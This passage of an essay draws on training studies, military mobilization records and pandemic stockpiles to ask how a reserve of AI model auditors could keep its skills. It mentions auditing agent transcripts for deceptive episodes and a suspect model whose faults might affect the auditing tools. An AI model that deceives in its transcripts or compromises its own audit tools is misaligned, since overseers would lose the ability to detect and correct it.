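A review of retraining in children's resuscitation, *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, also supports short gaps between sessions. Studies with refreshers at least once a month reported better performance in simulations, while results were mixed with longer gaps. Even two minutes of practice a month might help. The review could not directly link that benefit to patient outcomes, and it warns that frequent sessions cost more and can lead to high dropout.

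A vetted pool could copy this by sending each member a short transcript with a known answer every month. Dropout would then matter as much as skill. If monthly practice raised the share of members who can do the task from 40% to 60%, but a third of the members left because they were tired of the exercises, the pool would have as many capable people as before, though fewer members to pay.

Another way to slow forgetting is overlearning, or continuing to practise after reaching the required standard. Tatel reports that a 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues found a moderate benefit of 0.63 standard deviations. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of a benefit, but 87% of the studies they reviewed lacked the information needed to tell. Overlearning probably suits the parts of an emergency response that stay the same for years, such as preserving server logs as evidence. An extra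 month of practice with one interpretability tool is less useful if engineers will replace the tool a few months later.

Occasional real use seems to help too. In studies where people had a few chances to use the skill between tests, Tatel found that accuracy declined more slowly, by about 0.06 standard deviations a month. Because this compares different studies, other differences among them could explain some of the effect.

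### Predicting which tasks people will forget

Army trainers can't refresh every skill, so the US Army paid for a method of predicting which ones soldiers would forget first. *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985) scores a task using ten questions, with points for each answer. A higher total means slower predicted forgetting. A table converts the total into the predicted share of a unit that could still do the task correctly after a given time without practice, up to a year. The method came from field tests of soldiers, and Rose and colleagues also checked it against such tests.

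In one simple part of a model audit, for example, a reservist opens a batch of agent transcripts, runs a standard filter over them, reads the flagged episodes, marks each as deceptive or innocent, and sends the doubtful ones to a second reader. The answers below are invented but plausible.

| Question | Answer for the transcript task | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a job aid, such as a checklist? | Yes | 1 |
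| How good is it? | Very good, with little else to remember | 25 |
| How many steps are there? | Two to five | 14 |
| Must the steps follow a set order? | Yes, all of them | 5 |
| Can people tell from the task itself whether they are doing it right? | Only for a few steps | 11 |
| Is there a time limit? | Yes, but fairly easy to meet | 35 |
| How demanding is the thinking? | Complex, with choices based on subtle clues | 3 |
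| How many facts must people memorize? | Four to eight | 13 |
| How hard are the facts to remember? | Not hard | 31 |
| How much motor skill does it take? | None | 2 |
| Total | | 140 |

For a task with a total of 140, the manual predicts that 36% of people can still do it 16 weeks after they last practised. In the earlier example, an agency had 200 experts on its list, but only half could both answer the call and leave their jobs. If 36% of those 100 still remembered the task, the agency would have 36 people able to do it.

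Changing the answers shows what would help. Without the checklist, the total falls to 114, and a perfect checklist raises it only to 151. Asking reservists to sort only the clear cases, which makes the thinking simple, raises it to 165. A time limit that is hard to meet cuts it to 105. Exercises therefore need realistic time limits, because Rose and colleagues tell users to rate a task as a test would present it, not as it would occur in an operation. A rating based on a relaxed exercise could predict decent performance from people who would do much worse with two days to clear a backlog.

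The Army's method predicts worse retention for tasks with many steps, yet Tatel found that people retained complex tasks somewhat better than simple ones. The way researchers score performance may explain part of the conflict. The Army's method predicts whether people will do the whole task correctly. If people have an independent 95% chance of remembering each step, they will get all of a two-step task right about 90% of the time, but all of a ten-step task only about 60% of the time. On a test that records the percentage of steps done correctly, they would average 95% on both tasks. Both measures matter for an audit, because a reader who catches most of the deceptive episodes is still useful, but one mistake in copying a server's memory could destroy the evidence.

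### Losing skills while working beside AI

Skills can also fade in people who work every day if AI does part of the work. This matters for a reserve because responders may have to work without their usual AI tools. If those tools run on the suspect model, they could share its fault. That would be a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a system and its backup.

The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, detailed in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The study was observational, so nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, began using AI that highlights possible growths. Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.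 The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Changes in the mix of patients or the season could have contributed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, similarly warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

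A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. Once the analysis adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the 36.3% was no real improvement on the original 31.9%.

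Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The loss may therefore be temporary. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after they stopped using AI were 0.93 times the original odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That is hard to reconcile with a lasting drop as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but a small lasting drop is still possible. The Norwegian trial had no comparison group, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. If the loss is temporary, it would affect a reserve most in its first days without AI, which are a large part of a two-week emergency.

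The evidence on learning new skills is stronger, because it includes randomized experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, without AI, those who had used the assistant scored 17 percentage points lower (0.74 standard deviations). They also hadn't completed the tasks significantly faster. The score gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because the unaided group had encountered and fixed more errors.

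Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, and those who handed over all the coding averaged 39%. Only two to seven people followed each pattern, and they chose it themselves, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping AI out of the comparison group. In one pilot study, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and in the next, about 25% did so despite a clearer warning. If reservists do a monthly exercise at home, some could also use AI, and their results would then overstate their own skill.

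*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested the memory of 55 programming students immediately after a programming session and again later. Among students who had used AI, 24% couldn't recall a single line of their code at the first test, and 41% couldn't at the second. Among students who had worked without AI, the figure was 4% both times. The students without AI had also spent about 50% longer on the work, which may account for some of the difference.

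Better controls can shrink these effects. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems with or without AI for about ten minutes, then took the AI away. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of the remaining problems and the group without AI solved 74%, but the rules for excluding weak participants had favoured the group without AI. A second experiment with 585 people fixed this, and the gap narrowed to 71% against 77%, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst.

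These experiments on learning can inform how to train a reserve, though none of them shows that an expert loses an old skill. Trainees should probably try each audit exercise themselves before they ask an AI for help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, similarly suggests that tools could encourage a first attempt, delay their help, or give only partial hints.

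### Forgetting and obsolescence

Nearly all experiments on skill decay retest people on the task they originally learned. A CPR manikin works the same way a year later, but a model auditor's tools and the models themselves change within months. Experiments on forgetting can't measure how much skill auditors lose to these changes, and remedies for forgetting don't address that loss.

Reservists may be unable to do the job because they have forgotten a procedure or because it no longer works on current models. Let m be the share who still remember the procedure and v the chance that it still works. If the two are independent, the expected share who can do the job is m × v. For example, if m is 30% and v is 40% after a year, the expected share is only 12%. Refreshers that raise m to 90% would bring this to 36%, and even perfect memory would bring it only to 40%. Refreshers on an outdated check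 could also do harm by making people quick and confident at using something that no longer detects anything.

An institution can distinguish forgotten skills from outdated ones by giving each member two exercises, one on the system they trained on and one on a current system. Members who fail both have probably forgotten their skills, and those who pass only the old one have outdated skills. The institution should also give the current exercise to a few full-time auditors, in case that exercise is simply harder.

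To limit forgetting, the experiments support short, frequent practice, good checklists and, where there is time, a few days of relearning before people start work. To keep skills from becoming obsolete, somebody has to rewrite the exercises and checklists whenever the models or tools change, and members need regular contact with current systems. Skills tied to one tool are best taught late, for the reason Ord gives for postponing specialized work. Under one of the two main theories of forgetting that Tatel describes, newly learned skills interfere with older ones, so reservists who may have to audit both this year's models and those from two years ago should keep the old checklists.

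Paid work on a current model lets reservists practice their skills and update them at the same time. If a full-time auditor costs $400,000 a year, as in the earlier comparison, hiring a reservist at the same rate for one week every three months costs about $31,000 a year. In the stocking example, doubling the ready fraction from 40% to 80% was worth at most $20,000 a year per member. Even if four weeks of auditing achieved that, each reservist would also need to produce at least $11,000 worth of useful audits a year to justify the expense.

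## Military reserves and weapons skills when they were called on

A mobilization tests an organization's records, equipment, plans and legal powers, as well as the individual skills measured in experiments on forgetting. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the US Army called up over 140,000 reservists and sent over 74,000 to the Gulf, according to *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Many support units left for the Gulf after about a month, but three combat brigades spent the war training in the United States.

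### Combat brigades that stayed at home

To limit the number of full-time soldiers, the Army kept some divisions a brigade short and assigned a National Guard brigade to "round out" each one in wartime. Guard soldiers train part-time, about 39 days a year. When two of these divisions left for the Gulf in August and September 1990, the Army sent full-time brigades with them instead. The Secretary of Defense activated three roundout brigades, each with about 4,000 soldiers, only in November and December.

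The brigades' commanders estimated that they needed 28 to 40 more days of training. Full-time trainers distrusted those estimates, made their own assessments and planned for 91 to 135 days, according to GAO's *National Guard* (1991). In the 48th Infantry Brigade, 19% of soldiers hadn't finished training for their assigned jobs, and 35% couldn't deploy because of dental problems or incomplete dental records. If the two problems were independent, only about 53% of the brigade's soldiers had neither when it reported for duty. Dentists and clerks could resolve many of the dental cases quickly, but the Army had no provision for peacetime dental exams of Guard soldiers, so it discovered the problem only after calling them up.

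Some peacetime routines had hidden how little the soldiers could do. One brigade had used the same outdated firing range so often that its crews knew where the targets were and how far away. Civilian employees kept the Guard's tanks in good order, but this gave the brigades' own mechanics little practice. When one brigade exercised in the California desert, on average only about half of its tracked vehicles were working, compared with 85 to 90% in full-time units. Supply clerks had trained on the Guard's ordering system rather than the Army's, and in one brigade they ordered parts for an older tank.

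Some of the retraining was for new skills rather than forgotten ones. The 256th Infantry Brigade had received a new armoured vehicle in March 1990, so 824 of its soldiers had to learn a new job.

The training took almost 9,000 full-time personnel, about two for every three Guard soldiers. The desert training centre assigned all 4,100 of its military staff to it for two months. One active division limited its own training to individual skills because most of its officers and sergeants were busy with the Guard. A reserve that needs this much help takes experienced people away from the emergency, and a plan that counts only the reservists will leave out the people needed to train them.

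The brigades stayed at home for other reasons besides poor training. The law at first limited reservists' active duty to 180 days, and the responsible Army commander said this delayed the call-up. The Army also had better brigades available. GAO's *National Guard* (1998) says that the full-time replacements did better on almost every objective measure and that the Guard brigades never caught up. The Army declared the 48th ready after 90 days, about when the ground war ended. It never ruled on whether the 155th Armor Brigade, which had also finished its training, was ready. The Army had no written criteria for these judgements, so the 90-day figure is a rough guide at best.

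The Defense Department thought GAO had overstated the difficulties. It replied that planners expected roundout brigades to leave with the reinforcements 30 to 90 days after a crisis starts, and had never meant them to leave on the first day. The 48th barely met that standard, and did so with more help than might be available in another war.

Later reforms didn't bring the time down much. GAO's *DOD Reserve Components* (1996) reported that none of the Guard brigades it reviewed had reached the proficiency required to deploy within 90 days. *Postmobilization Training Resource Requirements* (Lippiatt, Crowley and colleagues, 1996) laid out a schedule for a heavy brigade that ran as many activities as possible in parallel, and it still took 102 days. More trainers can shorten the work only so far, because crews have to be competent before platoons can train, and platoons before battalions, which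 is an example of Ord's serial depth. NGAUS's *Army Should Rethink How It Deploys Guard, Reserve* reports that the research organization RAND concluded in 2019 that "few, if any" reserve combat brigades could be ready in time for most demands.

### Support units

The Guard as a whole did much better than its three best-known brigades. In its reply to GAO, the Defense Department said that 297 Guard units with 37,040 soldiers had gone to the Gulf. Battalions left an average of 33 days after activation, and brigades and groups after 31 days. The units sent included two field artillery brigades, so part-time soldiers could evidently prepare for some kinds of combat.

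In testimony to Congress, GAO (1992) attributed the roundout brigades' problems to the complex skills that large manoeuvre units require and to a peacetime training system that had not worked. A transport company can be useful once its drivers can drive and its trucks run, but a tank brigade also has to coordinate thousands of people, which the Defense Department considered the hardest leadership task in the Army. Part-time soldiers had little chance to practise this because their annual two-week training mostly involved platoons and companies.

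The average of about a month still overstates how ready the support units were. The Army chose the readiest ones it could find, held them to a lower standard than combat units, and filled their gaps with people and equipment from units that were staying behind. GAO also found that departure dates rather than proficiency determined how long units trained, and that some finished training in the Gulf, so the average partly reflects the shipping schedule. Taking people and equipment from the remaining units would have mattered more in a longer war, because the Army had already used nearly all its heavy and medium truck units, water units and graves registration units.

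Medical units were especially weak. GAO's testimony on them, also titled *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), described many reserve medical staff as unfit or untrained. If the ground war had lasted much longer, the Army would have been ill prepared to care for its wounded.

Some units that were ready stayed at home. The Army spent about $6 million a year on the 336th Signal Command, which had trained for operations in the region and won praise for its proficiency. Central Command, the headquarters running the war, at first thought it didn't need a signal command. When it decided in October that it did, it kept the improvised organization it had already set up. A reserve that isn't available in the first weeks can go unused, because people find another way to do the work and then have little reason to switch.

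### Recalling former soldiers

The Individual Ready Reserve consists mainly of people who have left the Army but still owe it some years of service. They belong to no unit and normally don't train. In January 1991 the Army recalled 20,920 of them with about ten days' notice. Most had left active duty within the previous year.

Of those called, 17,310 (83%) reported. Planners had expected 70%, based on earlier call-ups. *United States Army Reserve in Operation Desert Storm* (Brinkerhoff, Silva and Seitz, 1992) shows that few of those who did not report had refused. The absentees included 2,185 people who were already serving in some other capacity and 706 who received exemptions. Leaving out those already serving, 92% reported. After following up the rest, the Army classified only 80 people as absent without leave, and later cleared most of them.

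Brinkerhoff and colleagues credit the Army's efforts to keep addresses current, remind members of their obligation, hold an annual muster and rehearse the notification system. They also note that the war was popular, which a reserve can't count on. Doctors were less willing than most, and about 2,000 resigned or retired shortly after the war, mainly because of money. Specialists with high civilian incomes lose more than most people when called up, so a reserve of experts may get a response rate below 83%.

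The Army's recall system was designed for a war in Europe. Its computers could call up the whole reserve almost automatically, starting with technical specialists, and assign everyone to one of 22 bases. In 1991 the Army wanted only about 20,000 people, mainly with combat skills, at nine bases. Staff had to discard the plan and improvise, and some personnel records went to the wrong base.

Another 14,189 reservists were assigned to particular headquarters to provide extra staff in the first days of a crisis. The Army used only 17% of them. Some were assigned to headquarters that had little to do with the war, and limits on the call-up kept others away until it was too late to help at the start.

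Recalled reservists had kept more of their skills than might be expected from laboratory averages. In *The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation DESERT STORM*, Evans (1992) found "little apparent decay" in the basic skills of a company of 241 infantrymen. Physical fitness was worse. In a broader study with the same main title, Terry, Evans and colleagues (1992) report that 51% of one company and 66% of another passed the full fitness test without preparation. On weapons tests, the recalled infantrymen compared well with new soldiers just completing training.

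These men had served for about three years and been away for only six months on average. An earlier Army study of many occupations, which Evans summarizes, found that job knowledge faded mostly within the first six months and weapons skills mostly after ten months. Tank crews and combat engineers lost more than infantrymen did.

In a 1993 exercise, Wisher, Kern and colleagues gave a five-day refresher course to 76 former combat engineers who had been away longer, some of whom had left active duty as much as ten years before (*Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve*, 1994). After the course, 75% of those who had once served a full tour passed a test of job knowledge, compared with 53% of those who had only completed initial training. Aptitude made a larger difference, with 93% of those in the upper half on the Army's entrance test passing, compared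 with 47% in the lower half. Time away had no systematic effect on what they knew before the course or how much they gained from it.

That result is compatible with skills fading over time, since relearning is quick. It suggests ranking a call-up list by how thoroughly people learned the job as well as how recently they left it. But the engineers were volunteers, the tasks were procedures with known steps, and neither the engineers nor the infantrymen had to coordinate a battle.

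### Regular rotation after 2001

During the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the Army began using many reserve units repeatedly. All three former roundout brigades served in Iraq between 2004 and 2006, each after roughly four to five months of training after mobilization. That was no faster than the 1990 plans, but the Army now had a date and a mission for each unit, so it could schedule the training in advance.

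GAO's *Reserve Forces* (2009) describes a five-year cycle in which units trained first for their original purpose and later for the mission they would actually have. A unit that spent the later years preparing to guard convoys, for example, could become much readier for the current war while practising less for a different one, such as a war with tank battles.

The main burden was on reservists' time. In 2007 the Defense Department set a goal of one year mobilized for every five at home. With 39 days of training in each year at home, that averages about 93 days of service a year, more than twice the peacetime amount. Unit membership also kept changing. *Reserve Component Unit Instability* (Lippiatt and Polich, 2010) found widespread turnover before deployment, mostly because soldiers left or couldn't deploy, and judged that much of it would remain even if several policy changes succeeded.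 In 2004 the Army planned to notify about 6,500 members of the Individual Ready Reserve that it might deploy them to fill gaps in units. According to NNBW's *Army Plans to Call Up Thousands of Reserve Troops*, most of those gaps existed because the Pentagon had already taken people with scarce skills out of the units.

### Technical knowledge that returned slowly

A factory can lose skill even while it keeps working. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), the economist C. Lanier Benkard studied how much labour Lockheed needed to build each TriStar, a wide-body airliner. The hours per aircraft fell as the company gained experience, but rose again when production slowed in the 1970s. Benkard estimated that, without new production, the company's stock of experience would shrink by about 39% a year, halving in 17 months. A company with experience worth 100 aircraft would have to build about four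 a month to maintain it. Experience with one version of the aircraft was only partly useful for the next. The likely causes of the loss were layoffs and turnover, so the figure includes skill lost when people left as well as what individuals forgot.

Some of the knowledge that leaves with them was never written down. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, draws on interviews with American weapons designers. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by working with those who have it and can't fully write down. The designers used it to judge whether a computer model was trustworthy, or whether a small change to a design mattered. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if such work stopped for long enough, the world could to some extent "uninvent" nuclear weapons, since later designers would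 have to rediscover part of the skill. As evidence, they pointed out that countries which already knew a great deal still needed years to build a bomb. British scientists had worked on the American bomb, yet Britain took from 1947 to 1952 to test its own. Much of that time went into producing the nuclear material, so the delay can't all be attributed to missing know-how.

A clearer case is Fogbank, the code name of a classified material that the United States made for warheads until the 1980s and needed again when it decided in 2000 to refurbish one type. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the responsible agency had kept few records of the manufacturing process, and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Recovering the process delayed the first refurbished warhead by about a year, to 2008, and added $69 million to the cost. Better records would have helped, but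 they would still have been incomplete because, according to a later account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original makers hadn't fully understood why their process worked. GAO also blamed an unrealistic schedule and poor management of known risks, so lost knowledge can't account for the whole delay.

Britain had a similar problem with nuclear submarines. It ordered its last Vanguard-class submarine in 1992 and its first three Astute-class submarines in 1997, and the gap in design work was longer. Meanwhile the shipyard at Barrow shrank from about 13,000 workers to about 3,000. By 2009 the Astute programme was 57 months late and £1.35 billion, or 53%, over budget. The American submarine builder Electric Boat was able to send experienced staff to help because it had kept designing and building submarines. The yard was also using new design software, and the Ministry of Defence had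 handed over responsibilities it once held, so here too it is uncertain how much of the delay and overspending the gap caused.

The United States has tried to prevent such losses among its warhead designers, who have not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992. Under the stockpile stewardship programme, they take apart a sample of warheads every year and investigate anything that has changed with age. They predict the effects with supercomputers and check the predictions against records of more than a thousand past tests and new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The two design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, review each other's work. Every year their directors must tell the government whether they think the weapons still work, so designers regularly make decisions that matter.

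Stewardship costs several billion dollars a year and maintains some skills better than others. Assessing an old design doesn't exercise all the skills needed to create a new one, so in 2015 Congress set up a further programme to exercise the full range. Experiments on parts of a weapon can show that a designer is wrong, but nobody has checked a judgement about a whole weapon against an explosion for more than thirty years. Stewardship shows that an institution can keep experts at work without the event they prepare for. It is harder to establish how much of the older designers' judgement the younger ones have acquired.

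### Why some capacities came back in weeks

| Capacity | What existed in the meantime | Time or delay in returning |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled infantrymen | Recent full-time experience | About a week and a half of refresher training |
| Former combat engineers | Earlier training, in some cases ten years old | Five days for most of those with a full tour |
| Guard support units | Part-time training, and transfers from other units | About a month |
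| Guard combat brigades | Part-time training, mostly in small groups | 91 to 135 days planned |
| Fogbank | Few records, and almost no experienced staff | First warhead about a year late |
| Astute submarines | A much smaller workforce | Programme 57 months late by 2009 |

The soldiers who recovered fastest had once practised the tasks thoroughly, and the Army still had manuals for those tasks and instructors who performed them every day. Fogbank had neither good records nor people still doing the work. The Guard brigades had manuals and 9,000 trainers, but many of their members had never fully learned to work together at that scale, so much of their "refresher" training was first-time learning. People who still do the work seem to matter more than documents, because they can answer questions that nobody thought to write down. Peacetime use keeps them in practice, provided that the reservists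 do the work themselves, but the Guard's mechanics had to leave it to others.

These cases differ in many other ways, and the table mixes individuals with large organizations. Building a submarine takes years even for people who have forgotten nothing, so a long delay is weak evidence that people forgot quickly. The table supports a rough ordering in which practised individual tasks return first, coordinated work second and undocumented expertise last, but it doesn't show how fast skills would decay in a different profession.

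A stronger objection is that soldiers and factories aren't much like research teams. A soldier relearns a known procedure, while a researcher often has to work out which procedure to use. A research team may also recover faster than a factory, because it can rerun saved code in minutes instead of rebuilding a production line. Weapons designers are the closest comparison, since they too interpret imperfect models of systems they can't fully test. But warheads change slowly, so a designer's experience stays relevant for decades.

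The comparison with an interpretability team holds best for the parts of the work that stay the same. Former members could probably relearn to run a standard analysis within days if they had once done it well and had good instructions. Recognizing that a network has compensated for the parts they disabled, as in Redwood Research's experiment, requires judgement more like the weapons designers', and a disbanded team might take much longer to recover it. A small group should therefore keep doing such analyses on current models and record its failed experiments as well as its finished methods. Reservists should practise on models they haven't seen before and set up their own tools, so that they aren't left unprepared like the gunners who knew their firing range or the mechanics who never repaired a tank. The institution must also decide in advance who will train them during an emergency, because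 the obvious teachers will already be working on the suspect model.

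## Pandemic stockpiles and standby factories

When Covid-19 arrived in early 2020, much of what the United States and Britain needed was missing, out of date or in short supply, even though masks and medicines should be easier to keep in reserve than soldiers, who can forget their training or resign. Both countries had also arranged for companies to deliver or make more in an emergency, but some of those arrangements failed too. Auditors and official inquiries have since identified many of the reasons.

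### What the United States had stored

The US government created what is now the Strategic National Stockpile in 1999 to treat victims of biological attacks. Congress later extended its mission to other public health emergencies. *Stockpile Responses*, a history by ASPR, the agency that runs the stockpile, counts more than 65 of them. The stockpile's purchases changed less than its mission. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) shows that from 2015 to 2021 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) committed about $4.8 billion to supplies, excluding Covid relief money. Nearly $3.5 billion of this was for supplies against anthrax and smallpox, and about $6 million, or 0.1%, was for masks, gowns and other protective equipment.

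Treatments for anthrax and smallpox have few customers besides the government, so production could stop if it stopped buying. HHS spent $1.7 billion on four products that its advisers particularly wanted to keep in production. These products also expire (one anthrax vaccine after four years, a smallpox pill after seven), so each one added to the stockpile adds a recurring replacement cost. Officials estimated that maintaining the existing stock and adding newly developed products would cost $1.8 billion in 2022, about twice that year's budget.

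The stockpile had once held far more masks. During the 2009 influenza pandemic it sent out more than 85 million N95s, which filter fine particles, according to ProPublica. The manufacturers' trade association urged the government to restock immediately, and an association of state health officials did the same in 2010, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. In 2011 the administration asked Congress for $655 million, somewhat more than the year before, but by 2013 the budget had fallen to $522 million. Officials gave priority to things they couldn't buy elsewhere. A former official explains in CBS News' *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year* that they preferred to develop new types of mask because they thought the government could quickly buy existing ones in a crisis.

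During the pandemic, HHS worked out what a 90-day supply would be. The stockpile of December 2019 fell far short of it:

| Item | Held in December 2019 | 90-day target | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| N95 masks | 12.6 million | 300 million | 4% |
| Surgical masks | 30.8 million | 400 million | 8% |
| Gloves | 16.9 million | 4,500 million | 0.4% |
| Gowns or coveralls | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2% |
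| Eye protection | 5.8 million | 18 million | 32% |
| Ventilators | 19,000 | 168,000 | 11% |

Planners in 2019 did not have these targets, so the targets are a better measure of the shortage than of the planners' performance. In March 2020, federal officials also estimated that a severe year-long pandemic would require 3.5 billion N95s. The stockpile held 0.4% of that number.

Activation went fairly well. *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, found that staff followed a plan written for influenza and sent out about 90% of the relevant stock in three shipments between 11 and 24 March 2020. Little was left to send after that. HHS placed its first bulk order for N95s on 12 March, and Fortune (2020) reported that large deliveries weren't due until the end of April.

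Ventilators need servicing even in storage. *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (The New York Times, 1 April 2020) reported that 2,109 stockpiled ventilators were unavailable, about 11% of the number held in December. Vyaire had serviced some of the machines until its contract ran out in late August 2019. It then challenged the government's decision to give a broader contract to a competitor, Agiliti. Agiliti received a stop-work order before it had started and got the job only on 24 January 2020. Its chief executive said he didn't know who had been responsible for the machines in the meantime, "or if anybody was".

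California received 170 ventilators that didn't work. A Vyaire manager said that most of the machines his company was hearing about had probably missed maintenance and weren't fundamentally broken. Some came out of storage with flat batteries or without oxygen hoses. Maintenance had stopped for about five months between contracts. It isn't clear how many of the faults arose in that time, but an inventory that only counted ventilators would not have shown the lapse.

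### Britain's influenza stockpile

Britain built its stockpile after the 2009 pandemic and prepared for another like it. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the country was "ill prepared" for any catastrophic emergency, although in 2019 many people at home and abroad had thought it was one of the best prepared. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. It was mostly about coping with the disease rather than stopping its spread, and officials all but abandoned it when Covid-19 came.

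The same assumption had determined what the warehouse held. Hallett (2026) explains in *Module 5 Report* that the health department wanted enough equipment for 15 weeks, the expected length of one wave of influenza. The department expected only hospital staff to use it, and only with patients who had symptoms. But the first wave of Covid-19 lasted about six months, people without symptoms spread the disease, and care homes, which officials had expected to buy their own equipment, needed it badly.

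Advisers did notice one gap before the pandemic, and in June 2019 they recommended buying 20 million gowns. The board responsible for the stockpile discussed this in October, but officials did not start buying until February 2020. Until then, the stockpile had no gowns except a small number in Northern Ireland. The department's most senior civil servant told the Inquiry that this pace was not unusual, because so many bodies had to be consulted.

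Britain relied on just-in-time contracts for further supplies. Suppliers would deliver equipment shortly before hospitals needed it, which was cheaper than keeping a larger stockpile. Officials checked every six months that suppliers could deliver, and activated the contracts on 31 January 2020. Then countries around the world started buying the same goods, mostly from China. The suppliers couldn't deliver, and there was no backup plan. A supplier could have passed the checks honestly, since each one took place when nobody else was placing emergency orders.

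England's stockpile was also hard to get at. It was all in one warehouse, which an official sent to investigate called "effectively a deep-freeze". Staff had to move whole pallets to other centres to split them into deliveries for individual hospitals. The health secretary had heard that Britain led the world in pandemic preparation, and learned the detailed condition of the stockpile only when he asked in February 2020.

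In November 2020 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported in *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* that the stockpile lacked much of the equipment Covid-19 required because it was meant for influenza. Between February and July 2020 the government spent £12.5 billion on protective equipment that would have cost £2.5 billion at 2019 prices. Hallett later found that almost £10 billion of the £14.9 billion spent on such equipment by mid-2022 was wasted. These losses probably overlap, since inflated prices are one form of waste, but by either measure improvising was extremely expensive.

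### Expiry, testing and rotation

Most protective equipment has a shelf life of five years. England held 3.8 million high-grade masks in January 2020, but officials expected only 1.3 million (34%) to be in date and usable by April. That 34% is a ready fraction, which the organizations in charge could have calculated from their own records at any time. A submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) put the expired share in Wales at 93% and mentioned Scottish masks more than ten years out of date. Hallett reports that Wales had none in date.

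An expired product may still work, because the expiry date marks how long the manufacturer guarantees its quality, and products often last well beyond that. Since 1986 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has run the Shelf Life Extension Program for drugs in military and other federal stockpiles. When a lot (a batch made together) nears its expiry date, laboratories test samples for strength, purity and other properties. If the samples pass, the FDA extends the date for the whole lot and keeps testing it in later years.

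*Stability Profiles of Drug Products Extended beyond Labeled Expiration Dates* (Lyon et al., 2006) reports results for 3,005 lots of 122 products. The FDA extended 88% of the lots by at least a year, and the average extension was 66 months. The extensions varied widely, even between lots of the same drug, so a fixed rule such as "add five years" could not safely replace testing. The drugs were in their original packaging in well-kept stores, so the results don't apply to a bottle in a bathroom cabinet. The Defense Department said that in 2016 the programme cost it $3.1 million and saved it from replacing $2.1 billion worth of drugs.

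Britain tested masks too, but it had let so many expire that it had to rush the testing in early 2020. It didn't have time to explain this properly to health workers, who lost confidence in the equipment. Regular testing would have avoided that and revealed years earlier which masks needed replacing.

Another remedy is rotation, in which hospitals use the oldest stock in their ordinary work and new goods replace it, so nothing has to expire. This works only if ordinary use is large enough. Rotating 300 million masks with a five-year life would require hospitals to take 60 million from the stockpile every year. Smallpox pills have hardly any ordinary use, so they can't be rotated. US law is also an obstacle because it doesn't authorize the stockpile to sell what it owns. Officials have asked Congress to change this.

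A supplier can also hold the stock and rotate it through its normal sales. According to GAO, US stockpile officials stopped using such contracts in 2017 because they found the arrangements weren't cost-effective or didn't improve preparedness, partly because of where the goods were stored. Officials signed new contracts during the pandemic, and now think supplier-held stock makes sense for an expensive drug with a short shelf life but usually costs more than a government warehouse for masks and gowns.

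Buying more equipment also raises upkeep costs. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *HHS Did Not Fully Comply With Federal Requirements*, HHS ordered about 198,000 ventilators in 2020 for nearly $2.9 billion, or roughly $14,600 each. By February 2022 the stockpile held 158,000, and officials expected to pay $111 million a year to store, maintain and repair them, about $700 per machine.

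### Factories on standby

A country can keep a factory ready to make a vaccine against a disease that doesn't exist yet, even though it can't stockpile the vaccine itself. In 2012 HHS chose three Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing, run by Emergent BioSolutions, Novartis and the Texas A&M University System. The government shared the cost of building or expanding the plants and committed $163 million to Emergent's plant in Baltimore. In normal times the centres would help smaller companies develop drugs and vaccines, which would bring in income and give the centres' staff practice. In an influenza pandemic, each centre would switch to making vaccine and produce 50 million doses within four months. Equipment with disposable plastic parts was supposed to make the switch quick, because workers could throw away whatever had touched the last product.

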